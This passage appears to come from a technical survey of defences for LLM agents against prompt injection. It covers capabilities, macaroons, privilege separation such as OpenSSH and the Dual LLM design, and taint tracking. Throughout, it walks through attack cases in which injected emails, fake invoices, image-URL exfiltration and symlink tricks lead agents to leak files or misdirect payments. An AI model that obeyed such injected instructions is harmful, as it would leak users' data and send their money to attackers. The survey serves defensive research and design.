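With capabilities, Hardy's compiler would start with a reference to its statistics file and to nothing else in the directory. The user would supply a reference to the file for debugging output, and the compiler would write to that file. It would not need to check the destination, because a user who could not write to the billing file would have no reference to it to pass.

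Miller and colleagues add that capabilities alone don't guarantee this result. They compare a careless program to a person who tries every key on the ring to open a locked door. If the compiler accepted a file name and searched its own capabilities for one that fitted, it could be confused again. The compiler has to keep track of what each capability is for, which is easy because its programmers can keep the two references in separate variables.

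A user can't type an unforgeable reference, but she can hand one over through the dialog for opening a file. Usually a text editor runs with access to all of the user's files, and her choice in the dialog only determines which one it opens. In a capability system, the editor starts with access to none of them. A trusted part of the operating system displays the dialog and gives the editor a reference to the file she clicks, so her click both names the file and grants access to it. Web browsers handle uploads in much the same way, giving the page the file that the user picked but no access to the others on her disk.

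The design avoids the weakness of approval prompts, which tired users accept without reading. The user has to choose a file anyway, so the system can infer permission from that choice.

### An agent that can write to one person

In the running example, an office worker asks her agent to summarise three emails for her manager, and one of the emails tells the agent to send a budget file to an outsider. The usual email tool takes an address and a text. A developer can replace it with a narrower tool in which ordinary code has already filled in the manager's address $m$:

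$$\text{send}_m(\text{text}) = \text{send}(m, \text{text}).$$

The model has a tool whose only input is the text, and references to the three emails but no other files. The outsider's email can still cause the model to try to steal the budget, but the model has no tool that opens the budget file and no field for the outsider's address. Both steps of the attack therefore fail, even if no component recognises the email as hostile.

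The outsider's email might still lead the model to write a summary that reports a false deadline, leaves out a colleague's objection, or links to a fraudulent login page. The manager would receive this summary from a trusted employee's account. The capability controls who receives the message but not whether its contents are true, so here it protects confidentiality much better than integrity.

### An assistant with many capabilities

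Most people want an assistant that can do more than one task. Suppose the same user has an assistant that handles all her mail and holds a capability for each of her contacts and each of her files. One of those contacts, a supplier she writes to regularly, sends an email asking the assistant to reply with the budget file attached. The assistant has a capability for the file and another for writing to the supplier, so it has both of the permissions the attack requires.

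Let $K$ be the set of actions that the assistant's capabilities allow, $u$ the user's request and $x$ the text that other people wrote. The model picks an action from both texts:

$$a = \mathcal{M}(u, x).$$

A correct capability system guarantees that the assistant can carry out $a$ only if $a \in K$, whatever $x$ contains. This protects the user well when $K$ contains only reading three emails and writing to the manager, since hardly anything in $K$ can do serious harm. The guarantee still holds when $K$ covers most of what she can do, but it then protects her from very little. The supplier can't add actions to $K$, but can influence which of them the assistant chooses.

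Miller and colleagues argue that a safe deputy must keep each authority tied to its purpose, which requires understanding the context in which the authority arrived. A model has no dependable equivalent of the compiler's two variables. Its tools appear as a list of descriptions, and the supplier's email is part of the same context as the user's request. In a pure capability system, the supplier could not refer to the budget file without already having access to it, but in an email the supplier only has to write "the budget" and the model looks for a matching capability, as the careless program did with its key ring.

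The user's own requests have the same problem. If she tells the assistant to "send it to Bob", both "it" and "Bob" are names that anyone can write, and some component has to match them to a document and an address. She may know two people called Bob. If the assistant searches her mailbox, it may also find an outsider who has set "Bob" as the display name on a new account. A lookup restricted to an address book that only she can edit would exclude the outsider, but not if the assistant could also add contacts from incoming mail.

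When a name is ambiguous, the assistant could show her the matching contacts and let her click one, as in the file dialog. This gives her control over the recipient but interrupts her. It doesn't help with tasks that run overnight or require the agent to find people she has never heard of.

### Names that lead to the wrong object

Coding agents have this problem even with file names, which are much more precise than "Bob". *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) collects attacks in which a check approves a name and a later step acts on a different object. In one, six coding assistants wrote to what looked like a project file but was a link to a file in the user's home directory. Their approval dialogs showed the link's name, so the assistants changed a file the user hadn't agreed to change. In another, an approved command for viewing a project's history accepted an option that made it overwrite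 the project's configuration.

Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), runs the agent in a sandbox that has almost no access of its own. To read a file, start a program or use the network, the agent sends a request to a separate program called the broker. The broker works out which object the name in the request refers to, applies its rules to that object, and then acts only on the object it checked. For a file read, it follows the path one folder at a time, refuses links that have appeared since the check, and uses the inode, the file system's internal number for a file, to confirm that it has reached the same file. A human approval applies to one request on one object, works once, and expires after ten minutes.

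Commey tested ZTAC on macOS against 74 scripted attacks, assuming the attacker controlled everything inside the sandbox. One comparison setup used a list of approved tools and commands, and another used the same list but ran each command in a sandbox.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded (of 74) | Attacks awaiting human review | Ordinary operations completed (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to tools | 74 | 0 | 46 |
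| List of approved tools | 66 | 0 | 46 |
| Approved tools and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 43 |

The two successful attacks sent a secret key to a server the rules allowed, once in an encoded form and once in two halves. The broker's scan for secrets detected neither. ZTAC also completed only four of seven longer workflows, partly because it doesn't let programs start other programs, which many build tools do. Its protection depends heavily on human approval, and 18 more attacks succeeded without that step. Commey used one small Python project and did not study how accurately reviewers decide.

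While building the test suite, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC itself. In seven of them, a name again led to the wrong object. In one case, a reviewer approved reading a harmless test certificate through a link. The agent then pointed the link at a file of passwords and used the approval to read that file. The fix was to tie approvals to the file rather than to the wording of the request. Commey built ZTAC to close these gaps and still left seven in it, so other developers are likely to miss some too.

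ZTAC isn't a pure capability system, since the agent still submits names, which are checked against a list of rules. But the broker can reliably find out what a path refers to at a given moment by asking the operating system. There is no comparable way to find out what "the budget" or "Bob" refers to.

### Macaroons

An operating system can protect capabilities because it controls the memory in which programs run. A company that gives an agent access over the internet doesn't control the agent's memory, so its credential has to be a string protected by cryptography. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are credentials of this kind that the holder can restrict before passing them on.

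The service that issues a macaroon has a secret key $k$. It signs an identifier with a keyed hash function, HMAC, whose output nobody can compute without the key. Each restriction, or caveat, then goes into a new signature that uses the previous signature as its key:

$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(k, \text{id}), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i).$$

The holder has the identifier, the caveats $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and the last signature $s_n$. Anyone with $s_n$ can add a caveat and compute $s_{n+1}$ without contacting the service. To remove the last caveat, the holder would need $s_{n-1}$, which they can't compute from $s_n$ because the hash function is one-way. When somebody presents the macaroon, the service recomputes the chain from $k$ and checks that every caveat holds. The office worker's software could start with a macaroon for her mail account, add "send only", "only to the manager" and "before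 6 p.m.", and give the result to the agent.

Tallam calls macaroons the closest ancestor of the paper's design. In that design, an agent's authority is the intersection of the permissions along the chain of people and programs that delegated to it. A plain macaroon is a bearer credential, so anyone with a copy can use it. The program around the model should therefore keep it out of the model's context, for the reason Boebert's example illustrates.

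### Delegation between agents

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. *DelegateGuard* applies weakening and revocation to these handovers. Each capability records its holder and purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, where the data may go, and how many more times it may be delegated. An agent can give another agent only a capability that is no broader in any of these respects and has fewer delegations left. If the user cancels a task, the monitor cancels every capability that descends from that task, so an agent that resumes after the cancellation can't continue.

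In one scenario, a worker has to format a summary of a confidential contract, and the contract contains an instruction to send the text to an outside web address. The worker's capability covers only replies to the user, so the monitor blocks the request. In 45 similar tests, one small open model attempted the attacker's action 42 times and another attempted it 44 times, and the monitor blocked every attempt. This mostly confirms that the code works as designed, because each attack required something that the capability clearly didn't cover.

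A harder set of 26 attacks mostly tried to misuse permissions that the agent did have. Three leaked data despite DelegateGuard, all through comments on a public code repository, where the task required the agent to post. A simple list of approved destinations for each workflow failed to stop the same three. DelegateGuard's capabilities did better than the list in two other tests of five attacks each. They blocked all ten attacks, and the list blocked none. In one test, a worker tried to act after the user had cancelled its task. In the other, it tried to send an approved destination data that it had no right to send.

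DelegateGuard's protection depends on the first grant in the chain. When the researchers added a single outside address to that grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 original attacks succeeded. Trusted code produces the grant from a template for each type of workflow, without inferring the user's intent from free text. DelegateGuard therefore helps most in a business that runs the same few workflows repeatedly. A general assistant would still need a way to turn a request like "send it to Bob" into a grant.

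### Permission for a single call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives the agent no lasting permissions. Each time the model proposes a tool call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a signed token for it. The token specifies the agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, and limits how long and how many times it can be used. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. A second component checks the token before the call reaches the tool.

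An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session if the new token satisfies

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \leq b, \quad e' \leq e, \quad d' < d,$$

where $a$ is the action, $r$ the resource, $b$ the number of calls, $e$ the expiry time and $d$ the number of further delegations. These rules can shorten a permission but can't narrow its resource. An agent with a token for transfers from an account can't turn it into a token for paying the landlord.

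The sample token also doesn't specify a recipient, which the model fills in as an ordinary value. The declared purpose offers little protection because the model supplies that too. AgentCap therefore checks separately where the recipient value came from. If an account number appears only in untrusted text, such as the description of an incoming payment, the engine doesn't issue the token. If the number also appears in the user's request, the payment can go ahead. In object-capability terms, the token carries permission without fully designating what it is for, and the origin check compensates for the missing recipient.

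Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two sets of simulated tasks with injected instructions. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, it fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered the share of tasks the agents completed by 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model and the test set.

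These results come from single runs. For AgentDojo, the researchers finalised the policies before the evaluation, but wrote them from descriptions of the tools and the user tasks in the benchmark. An organisation that doesn't know its users' requests in advance would find it harder to write suitable policies. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o targeted only the text of its reply, so a check on tool calls couldn't stop them. Others used inputs that the policy left unprotected, or values from unlabelled fields.

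### Capabilities as tags on data

AgentCap's check on a value's origin is close to what CaMeL calls a capability, a tag that records where a value came from and who may read it. Commey describes CaMeL as checking capabilities before tool calls, which sounds like the older, object-capability meaning. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao are more informative, grouping CaMeL with systems that use provenance and security labels. The word has been used in other senses before. POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems, applies it to a fixed set of flags on a running program, one of which lets the program change the owner of any file on the machine.

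An object capability lets its holder act, and passing it on spreads that permission. One example is the tool that writes only to the manager, without which an agent can't write to the manager at all. A tag in CaMeL is attached to a piece of data, and an interpreter checks it when the data is about to enter a tool call. The tag grants no permission by itself, and copies of the data should carry the same restriction.

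Object capabilities can be combined with tags that limit who may receive data. In the supplier's attack, the assistant has a legitimate capability for the budget file and another for writing to the supplier, so object capabilities alone would let it email the file's contents to the supplier. If those contents carry a tag that limits them to the user's colleagues, the interpreter can block them from messages to the supplier and still let the assistant answer the supplier's other questions.

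## Splitting a program by privilege

Capabilities protect a general assistant poorly because the model that reads the supplier's email also decides how to use the user's permissions. Privilege separation gives these two jobs to different parts of a program, so the part that reads hostile input has little authority. This works very well for ordinary software, and agent designers have copied it closely. It protects agents less completely because the part that reads hostile input usually produces text that somebody will rely on.

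### OpenSSH

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to a computer over a network. Its server originally ran with superuser privileges, which let a program do almost anything on the machine. The server needed these privileges to check passwords, prove its identity with a secret key, and start a session under the user's account. But the same process parsed data from anyone who connected, so one bug in the parsing code could give a stranger control of the machine.

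A sandbox around the server would not have helped much. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, point out that a sandbox can't detect whether someone has logged in, so it has to allow everything a logged-in user might do. They split the server instead. For each connection, a privileged process called the monitor starts an unprivileged child process, which handles all communication with the network. The child runs under an otherwise unused account, and the only directory it can access is empty and read-only. For any operation that requires privileges, it sends the monitor a request.

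The monitor accepts only a few types of request, depending on how far the login has progressed:

1. At first the child may request parameters for setting up encryption and a signature that proves the server's identity, once each. The monitor returns the signature, but no request makes it release the secret key.
2. Once encryption is working, the child may submit a user name and learn whether that user may log in.
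3. The child may then submit a password. The monitor checks it against the password database and reports success or failure.
4. After a successful login, the child passes its state to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new child that has the user's permissions and no others.

The new child can still request a few privileged operations, such as opening a terminal. The monitor opens the terminal and passes the child a reference to it, which works like an object capability. If the child sends a request that isn't valid at the current stage, the monitor shuts down.

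An attacker who uses a bug to take full control of the child before logging in can run any code there, but can't read the machine's files, interfere with other processes or obtain the secret key. The attacker can still open connections to other machines on the local network, gather some information about the system, and use up memory and processor time. Malformed requests might also expose a bug in the monitor, so Provos and colleagues kept the list of requests short and the checks strict. An attacker who takes over the child after logging in gets only the permissions of the account they logged in to.

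About two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, now ran without special privileges, and the monitor had 900 lines. Provos and colleagues estimated that two thirds of new bugs would therefore not lead to extra privileges, although this assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. Past bugs are better evidence. The design would have kept attackers from gaining superuser access through several of them, including some that were still unknown when the developers wrote it. One was in a compression library, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. Separation also barely slowed the program. OpenSSH's documentation now describes separation as mandatory.

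### Web browsers

A browser also has to process untrusted data, since any page it opens may be hostile. Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) recount in *IsolateGPT* that browsers first relied on access rules such as the same-origin policy, which restricts what a page from one site can do with data from another. When these rules proved inadequate, developers added sandboxes and separate processes, most recently with Chrome's Site Isolation. A page that exploits a bug in the browser's rendering code then controls a process with little access to anything else.

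Browser developers have a rule of thumb called the Rule of 2. In the version in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025), a component may have at most two of untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege. An ordinary agent has all three. Most useful tasks involve untrusted text, and nobody can verify the model, so privilege is the obvious one to remove.

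### The Dual LLM design

The Dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, splits an agent by privilege into two language models and a controller made of ordinary code. The planner, which Willison calls the Privileged LLM, receives the user's request and chooses tool calls. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller runs the tools and stores their results in variables. The planner sees only the names of these variables, but it can pass the variables to a tool or to the quarantined model.

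In the running example, one of the three emails to be summarised asks the agent to send an outsider the budget file. Suppose the planner already has the manager's address from a trusted source. The task then proceeds as follows:

1. The controller gives the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner requests a mail search for the project's name.
3. The controller runs the search and stores the three emails as VAR1. It tells the planner only that VAR1 now exists.
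4. The planner requests a call to the quarantined model with the prompt "Summarise these emails: VAR1".
5. The controller replaces the variable's name with the emails and runs the quarantined model. This model reads the outsider's instruction and may follow it, but it can only write text. The controller stores that text as VAR2.
6. The planner requests an email to the manager with VAR2 as the body.
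7. The controller inserts the text and sends the email.

The planner never reads the instruction to send the budget file, so the file is not sent. The quarantined model resembles OpenSSH's child process but has even less power, because it can only answer when the planner calls it, while the child can send requests to the monitor.

The protection depends on keeping the quarantined model's output away from the planner. Text remains untrusted even after other models rewrite it, because an injected model can copy the attack into its answer. Willison allows an exception when the controller can confirm that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories. The user can also defeat the design by pasting text from a hostile web page into her request, which the planner reads in full. Willison called the solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and any mistake that shows untrusted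 text to the planner removes the protection.

### Fixing the plan in advance

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* lists the Dual LLM design as one of six ways to restrict an agent. Several of them prevent untrusted text from influencing which tools the agent uses, but the text can still affect other things.

| Pattern | Restriction | What untrusted text can still affect |
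|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Results that go straight to the user |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | The inputs to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | How the agent treats that document |
| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted data only through variables | The contents of the variables |
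| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program before the agent reads untrusted data | The values the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the removal |

In plan-then-execute, a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss becomes two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third call. But fixing the list of calls gives little protection when the tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that commits to two file commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive.

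A fixed plan also rules out some tasks. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of calls completes it whatever the data turn out to be. If $D$ is the set of possible states of the user's mailbox and files, and $T(d)$ is the set of call sequences that complete the task in state $d$, this means

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} T(d) \neq \varnothing.$$

An agent can choose its tool calls for summarising three emails before reading them, because the same calls work for any three emails. To complete whatever is due today on a to-do list, it must first read the list to know which tools it needs. Costa and colleagues' planner, FIDES, hides a tool result from the model only when showing it would restrict later calls.

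In code-then-execute, the planner writes a program, which can express more complicated tasks than a list of calls. For the boss's schedule, the program has three lines: read the calendar, have a language model without tools format the entries, and email the result.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, works this way. According to a later post by Willison, it converts the user's command into steps in a Python-like language, then checks each step's inputs and outputs so that data goes only where it should. Willison presents CaMeL as addressing a flaw in the Dual LLM design. The checks matter because fixing the plan does not make the values in it safe to use.

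### An invoice with the attacker's account number

Suppose a user asks her agent to pay this month's invoice from a caterer. Under the Dual LLM design, the planner requests a search for the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the amount and the account number, and passes both to the payment tool. An attacker has sent an email that looks like the caterer's invoice but gives the attacker's account number. The quarantined model extracts that number correctly, and the controller sends the payment to the attacker's account.

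The agent followed its plan exactly. If $u$ is the user's request and $x$ the untrusted email, the design guarantees that the calls depend only on the request, but the values in them depend on the email:

$$\text{calls} = \mathcal{P}(u), \qquad \text{values} = \mathcal{Q}(x),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the planner and $\mathcal{Q}$ the quarantined model. The email didn't have to contain any instructions, so a perfect detector of injected instructions would have found nothing.

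Kim, Choi and Lee call this data injection and compare it to attacks on ordinary software that change a program's data without adding any code. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a survey by Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), also lists malicious data, such as false values for financial transactions, as a separate kind of attack. A list of approved accounts, like ScopeGate's, would stop this payment but would not help with the first invoice from a new supplier, because the only account number available may be the one on the invoice.

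### A summary that misleads its reader

The summary in the running example has the same weakness. Its recipient is fixed, as with the tool that writes only to the manager, but the outsider's email can still make the quarantined model write that the manager must approve a payment by noon. Beurer-Kellner et al. add that the summary could contain another injection aimed at a colleague's assistant.

Text can also leak secrets even if the quarantined model makes no tool calls. A model that drafts a reply to an attacker could hide confidential details in invisible characters. Willison describes an attack in which injected text makes the model write the address of an image on the attacker's server and include private data in that address. When the user's software displays the answer, it requests the image and sends the data to the attacker. A link works similarly but requires a click. The text could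 also persuade the user to copy a scrambled string containing her own data into a form on the attacker's site in return for a funny picture.

Ordinary code can deal with some of this. Willison recommends allowing links and images only from approved addresses, and a controller could also remove invisible characters. But the controller can't remove a false deadline, because a false deadline can be worded exactly like a true one.

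### What the OpenSSH monitor can check

OpenSSH's monitor accepts small, typed requests, each starting with its length and a number for the type of operation. More importantly, the monitor can independently verify that a request is justified. It checks passwords against its own database, and for challenge-response logins it stores the challenge and checks the user's answer against it. An attacker who controls the unprivileged child process gains nothing by falsely claiming that a user has logged in, because the monitor relies only on its own check.

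The useful output of a quarantined model is often free text, such as a summary of emails, and the controller has nothing to compare it with. Someone has to read the emails to find out whether the summary is accurate, and another model that read them would be exposed to the same hostile text. Restricting the output to a narrower data type reduces the problem but doesn't always remove it. An attacker's account number would pass a type check, as the changed payout account did in LangChain, so catching it requires comparing the number with a record the attacker couldn't change.

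Bad output also reaches different people in the two systems. Each OpenSSH connection has its own child process, so an attacker who corrupts one mostly disrupts their own session. A quarantined model works on the user's behalf, so its mistakes reach them, their manager or their bank.

Some agent tasks do resemble OpenSSH. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that looks for invoices among many files by having an isolated model answer yes or no for each one. A hostile file can cause a wrong answer about itself, but it can't affect the answers about other files. Its contents may still cause trouble if the agent later uses them.

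### IsolateGPT

Wu and colleagues built IsolateGPT for assistants that run apps from many developers, where any app might be malicious. Each app runs in its own process, called a spoke, with its own language model and memory. A central hub receives the user's request, plans which apps it needs, and routes messages between them. The models never exchange messages directly. Ordinary code at both ends sends and receives the messages, and each app has to declare in advance which formats it sends and accepts.

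If the outsider's email makes the email app request the budget file from a cloud storage app, the request goes to the hub. The hub compares the request with the plan it made before the app read the email. Since summarising emails doesn't require cloud storage, the user sees a permission dialog with a warning. Wu and colleagues tested a similar attack on a version without isolation. The email got the assistant to send out a confidential document and then delete the original email and the sent message. IsolateGPT blocked the attack because the email app couldn't reach the document without the user's consent.

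Isolation also helps when nobody is attacking. In another test, a travel app requested any personal information the user had already shared. Without isolation, the assistant gave the app the user's medical history from an earlier doctor's appointment, while IsolateGPT asked the user first.

Code drops any message that doesn't match the declared format. Wu and colleagues suggest that code may also be able to approve dates, whole numbers and web addresses without involving the user. Strings of ordinary text go to the user for approval, because there is no reliable way to detect malicious instructions in them. Approving web addresses automatically seems too permissive, since a well-formed address can carry stolen data, as in Willison's image attack.

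IsolateGPT doesn't try to prevent attacks within a single app. An email app can both read the mailbox and send mail, so an email containing injected instructions could make it forward a confidential one. The only obstacle would be the confirmation that IsolateGPT requires before any irreversible action, such as sending a message.

### Prompt Flow Integrity

Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), by Kim and colleagues, is closer to the Dual LLM design but adds a check on how the agent uses untrusted data. A trusted agent plans the task with the user's full permissions, and an untrusted agent reads outside text. The untrusted agent may have some tools, such as web search or a sandboxed command line. This agent has its own access token, so the services behind those tools can enforce its limits. The trusted agent sees only a label, such as DATA0, for each untrusted item, and PFI substitutes the contents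 when a tool needs them.

PFI alerts the user in two situations. One is when untrusted data is about to be used in an action that the untrusted agent couldn't perform itself. In the invoice example, the payment would trigger an alert showing the account number and the email it came from. The user could then compare the number with an old invoice and have a real chance of noticing the fraud.

The other situation is when the trusted agent needs to follow untrusted text, such as installation instructions that the user has asked it to find online and carry out. A fixed plan can't handle this task because the right commands depend on the page's contents. PFI shows the instructions to the user and asks whether she trusts them. If she does, they go into the trusted agent's context as ordinary text. PFI can therefore do more than a design that never shows the planner untrusted data, but a single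 mistaken approval is enough to expose the agent that holds full permissions to a hostile page's instructions.

PFI relies heavily on users' decisions about its alerts. When Kim and colleagues tested it, no attacks succeeded, but they counted an attack as a failure whenever an alert warned the user about it. They also report no false alarms, but they define an alert as correct whenever untrusted data enters a privileged action, even if the data is harmless. A user could therefore see many correct alerts about ordinary news summaries before one about a phishing link. In one set of test tasks, PFI produced about 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for a system that asked about every tool call. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may lack the expertise to judge an alert or may approve it for convenience.

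Models also had difficulty working with data they couldn't read. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that an ordinary agent completed and PFI didn't. In more than half, the trusted agent used a data label incorrectly. The researchers expect better prompts or training to reduce these failures, which make PFI less useful but not less secure.

In the running example, PFI would alert the user before emailing the summary, because the summary comes from untrusted emails. The alert would show her the text and its sources. To find out whether the noon deadline was real, she would have to read the emails she had asked the agent to summarise.

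## Following untrusted data (taint tracking)

Prompt Flow Integrity labels each untrusted item, so it can trace a summary back to untrusted emails. Taint tracking similarly follows data through a whole program, marking data from untrusted sources and anything the program computes from it. A check before a risky action can then detect whether an outsider might have influenced the action. This works well in ordinary programs because each operation has known inputs. With a language model, developers have to assume that everything in the context influenced the output, or find a way to narrow down what did.

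### Sources, sinks and the rules between them

A source is a place where untrusted data enters a program, and the tracker marks data that arrives there. Propagation rules determine which computed results are also marked. A sink is an operation that could do harm with marked data, so the tracker checks its inputs before it runs. A sanitiser makes data safe or confirms that it is safe, and the tracker then removes the mark.

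Perl, a programming language that many early websites used, has a taint mode that does all this automatically. Its sources include command-line arguments, environment variables and the contents of files. Perl stops the program before it uses marked data in a command that starts another program or changes a file. The sanitiser is a pattern match. A programmer who expects a user name can extract a run of letters and digits from the input, and Perl treats the extracted text as clean. Perl doesn't check how strict the pattern is, so a pattern that accepts anything also removes the mark.

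TaintCheck (Newsome and Song, 2005) works on compiled programs without their source code. It marks bytes that arrive from the network and follows them through every processor instruction that moves data or does arithmetic. An attacker who exploits a memory bug often tries to overwrite the address where the program will continue, so TaintCheck raises an alarm if that address derives from marked bytes. TaintDroid (2010) instead marks private data on Android phones, such as the phone's location, and reports when an app sends it over the network.

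In an agent, the sources and sinks are mostly tools. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) defines a source as any tool whose result may contain attacker-controlled text, such as a web search. A sink is any tool that can have a security-relevant effect, such as one that sends email. Developers can usually list the sources and sinks easily, but the propagation rule is harder to get right.

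### Five lines of code

Suppose the office worker's assistant runs a fixed program that emails a summary to her manager, or to a deputy if the matter is urgent. Write $t(x) = 1$ if $x$ carries a mark and $t(x) = 0$ if it doesn't. A simple rule marks a result if any of the data that went into it carries a mark:

$$t(z) = t(x_1) \lor \dots \lor t(x_n).$$

The table applies this rule to each line. The names "deputy" and "manager" stand for addresses in the program's own code, so they are not marked.

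| Line | Mark under the simple rule | Can the email's author change the value? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `note = read_email()` | $t(\text{note}) = 1$, because this is a source | Yes |
| 2. `text = "Summary: " + note` | $t(\text{text}) = 0 \lor 1 = 1$ | Yes |
| 3. `title = first_7_letters(text)` | $t(\text{title}) = t(\text{text}) = 1$ | No, it is always "Summary" |
| 4. `to = deputy if "urgent" in note else manager` | $t(\text{to}) = 0 \lor 0 = 0$ | Yes, by writing "urgent" |
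| 5. `send(to, title, text)` | Sink: receives marks 0, 1 and 1 | |

Line 3 shows over-tainting. The title is marked even though no outsider can change it, so a policy that required an unmarked title would block a harmless email. A tracker that marked each letter separately would avoid this, and TaintCheck marks individual bytes.

Line 4 shows under-tainting. The outsider decides who receives the email, but the address comes from the program, so it carries no mark and the sink accepts it. The outsider's data determined which branch ran (an implicit flow) instead of being copied into the address (an explicit flow). Perl's taint mode also leaves the result of such a choice unmarked.

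To catch this, a tracker can count the condition under which a line runs. *SPA* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan step by step, does so by adding a mark for the program's current position, $pc$:

$$t(z) = t(x_1) \lor \dots \lor t(x_n) \lor t(pc).$$

The choice in line 4 depends on the email, so $t(pc) = 1$ there and the address is marked. It would be marked even if both branches set it to the manager's address, which is another case of over-tainting.

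Ignoring implicit flows is risky if an attacker can influence the program. A program can copy a whole text without any explicit flow by testing each letter in turn ("if it is an a, write an a") and writing its own unmarked letters. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that such leaks can be efficient, and that tracking that ignores control flow is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. Data and control are almost completely interchangeable in a language model's context.

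### What a language model does to a mark

An instruction that adds two numbers has two inputs and one output, so the rule for marking its output is obvious. But a language model computes each output token from all the text before it. In a transformer, the usual architecture, information moves between token positions only through attention, in which each position takes a weighted mixture of the positions before it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sightline* that a piece of text can have a first-order effect on the output (one that shows up under very small changes) only if later positions attend to it. A tracker could safely leave out text that received no attention.

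In practice, a model gives every piece of text at least a little attention, so a nonzero attention weight doesn't show that a text influenced the output. A tracker also can't treat a very small weight as proof that the text had no effect. Xu and colleagues construct an example in which an input receives a weight of about two billionths, yet changing that input flips the output. They found nothing so extreme in real calls. In all 11,746 cases of real influence they examined on one model, at least 11 of its 1,152 attention heads gave the text a weight of 1% or more.

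A model can carry content forward in different words, which string comparison can miss. In a test case by Cai and colleagues, a web page contains hidden instructions for a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, rewritten in "polished analyst language". The memo reveals the patient's diagnosis and treatment but contains no exact string from the source.

Untrusted data can also influence which tool the agent calls. In another case from Cai and colleagues, a poisoned search result contains an instruction to submit the agent's findings to an outside server before doing anything else, and the agent calls a different tool as a result. They say that such attacks leave no trace in the data that reaches the sink. In this example, however, the attacker's web address appears in the call, so a string match would have found it. An instruction to delete a file the user already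 owns would be harder to find that way.

### The safe rule and its cost

With no reliable way to rule anything out, the safe rule is to give the output the marks of everything in the context. If $m_1, \dots, m_k$ are the messages so far and $m_{k+1}$ is the model's next output,

$$t(m_{k+1}) = t(m_1) \lor \dots \lor t(m_k).$$

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls taint propagation through language models an open problem and says developers can currently assume only this rule. Costa and colleagues, whose FIDES planner can use the rule, describe it as sound but possibly too conservative.

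The output becomes part of the context for the next step, so one marked message marks everything that follows. Suppose the office worker's agent has sent the summary and she now asks it to book a meeting room. The outsider's email is unrelated but still in the conversation, so the booking is marked too. If the policy requires bookings to be free of untrusted influence, the agent has to refuse or ask her, and do the same for every later request until something clears the context. Showing the planner a variable in place of the email, as the Dual LLM design does, avoids this only if the planner never has to read the email itself.

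How much of this marking is unnecessary depends on the program. Xu and colleagues found that, in model calls in open-source software, only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. The safe rule is mostly accurate there, probably because programmers rarely put a document into a prompt for no reason. An agent's history accumulates material from earlier steps, so more of it is likely to be irrelevant. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 tasks in shopping, payments and flight booking, with marks on private data. A rule that marked a call whenever the context held any private data led to unnecessary confirmation requests in 11 of them.

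### Removing text before the model answers

One way to get a more precise mark is to find out whether the model needed the untrusted text and, if it didn't, to have the model answer again without it. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, developed this method. With just two kinds of document, trusted and untrusted, it works as follows:

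1. The model reads all the documents $C$ and writes an answer $y$.
2. The system measures how well the model predicts $y$ from all the documents and from the trusted ones alone. The score $U$ is negative perplexity, which is higher when the model finds the text less surprising.
3. If the score drops by no more than a chosen tolerance $\lambda$, so that $U(y \mid C) - U(y \mid C_{\text{trusted}}) \leq \lambda$, the model writes a new answer from the trusted documents alone.
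4. The system discards $y$ and returns the new answer without a mark. If the score drops further, it returns $y$ with the mark.

In one test conversation, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted search result gives about 8.4 million and an untrusted one gives around 8 million. The model can answer from the trusted result, so the answer doesn't need to be marked as untrusted.

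The measurement in step 3 is only an estimate. If the estimate wrongly indicates that the untrusted documents didn't matter, the new answer may be worse, but the model still wrote it with no untrusted documents in its context. This guarantee holds even if the documents contain injected instructions, provided their original labels are correct.

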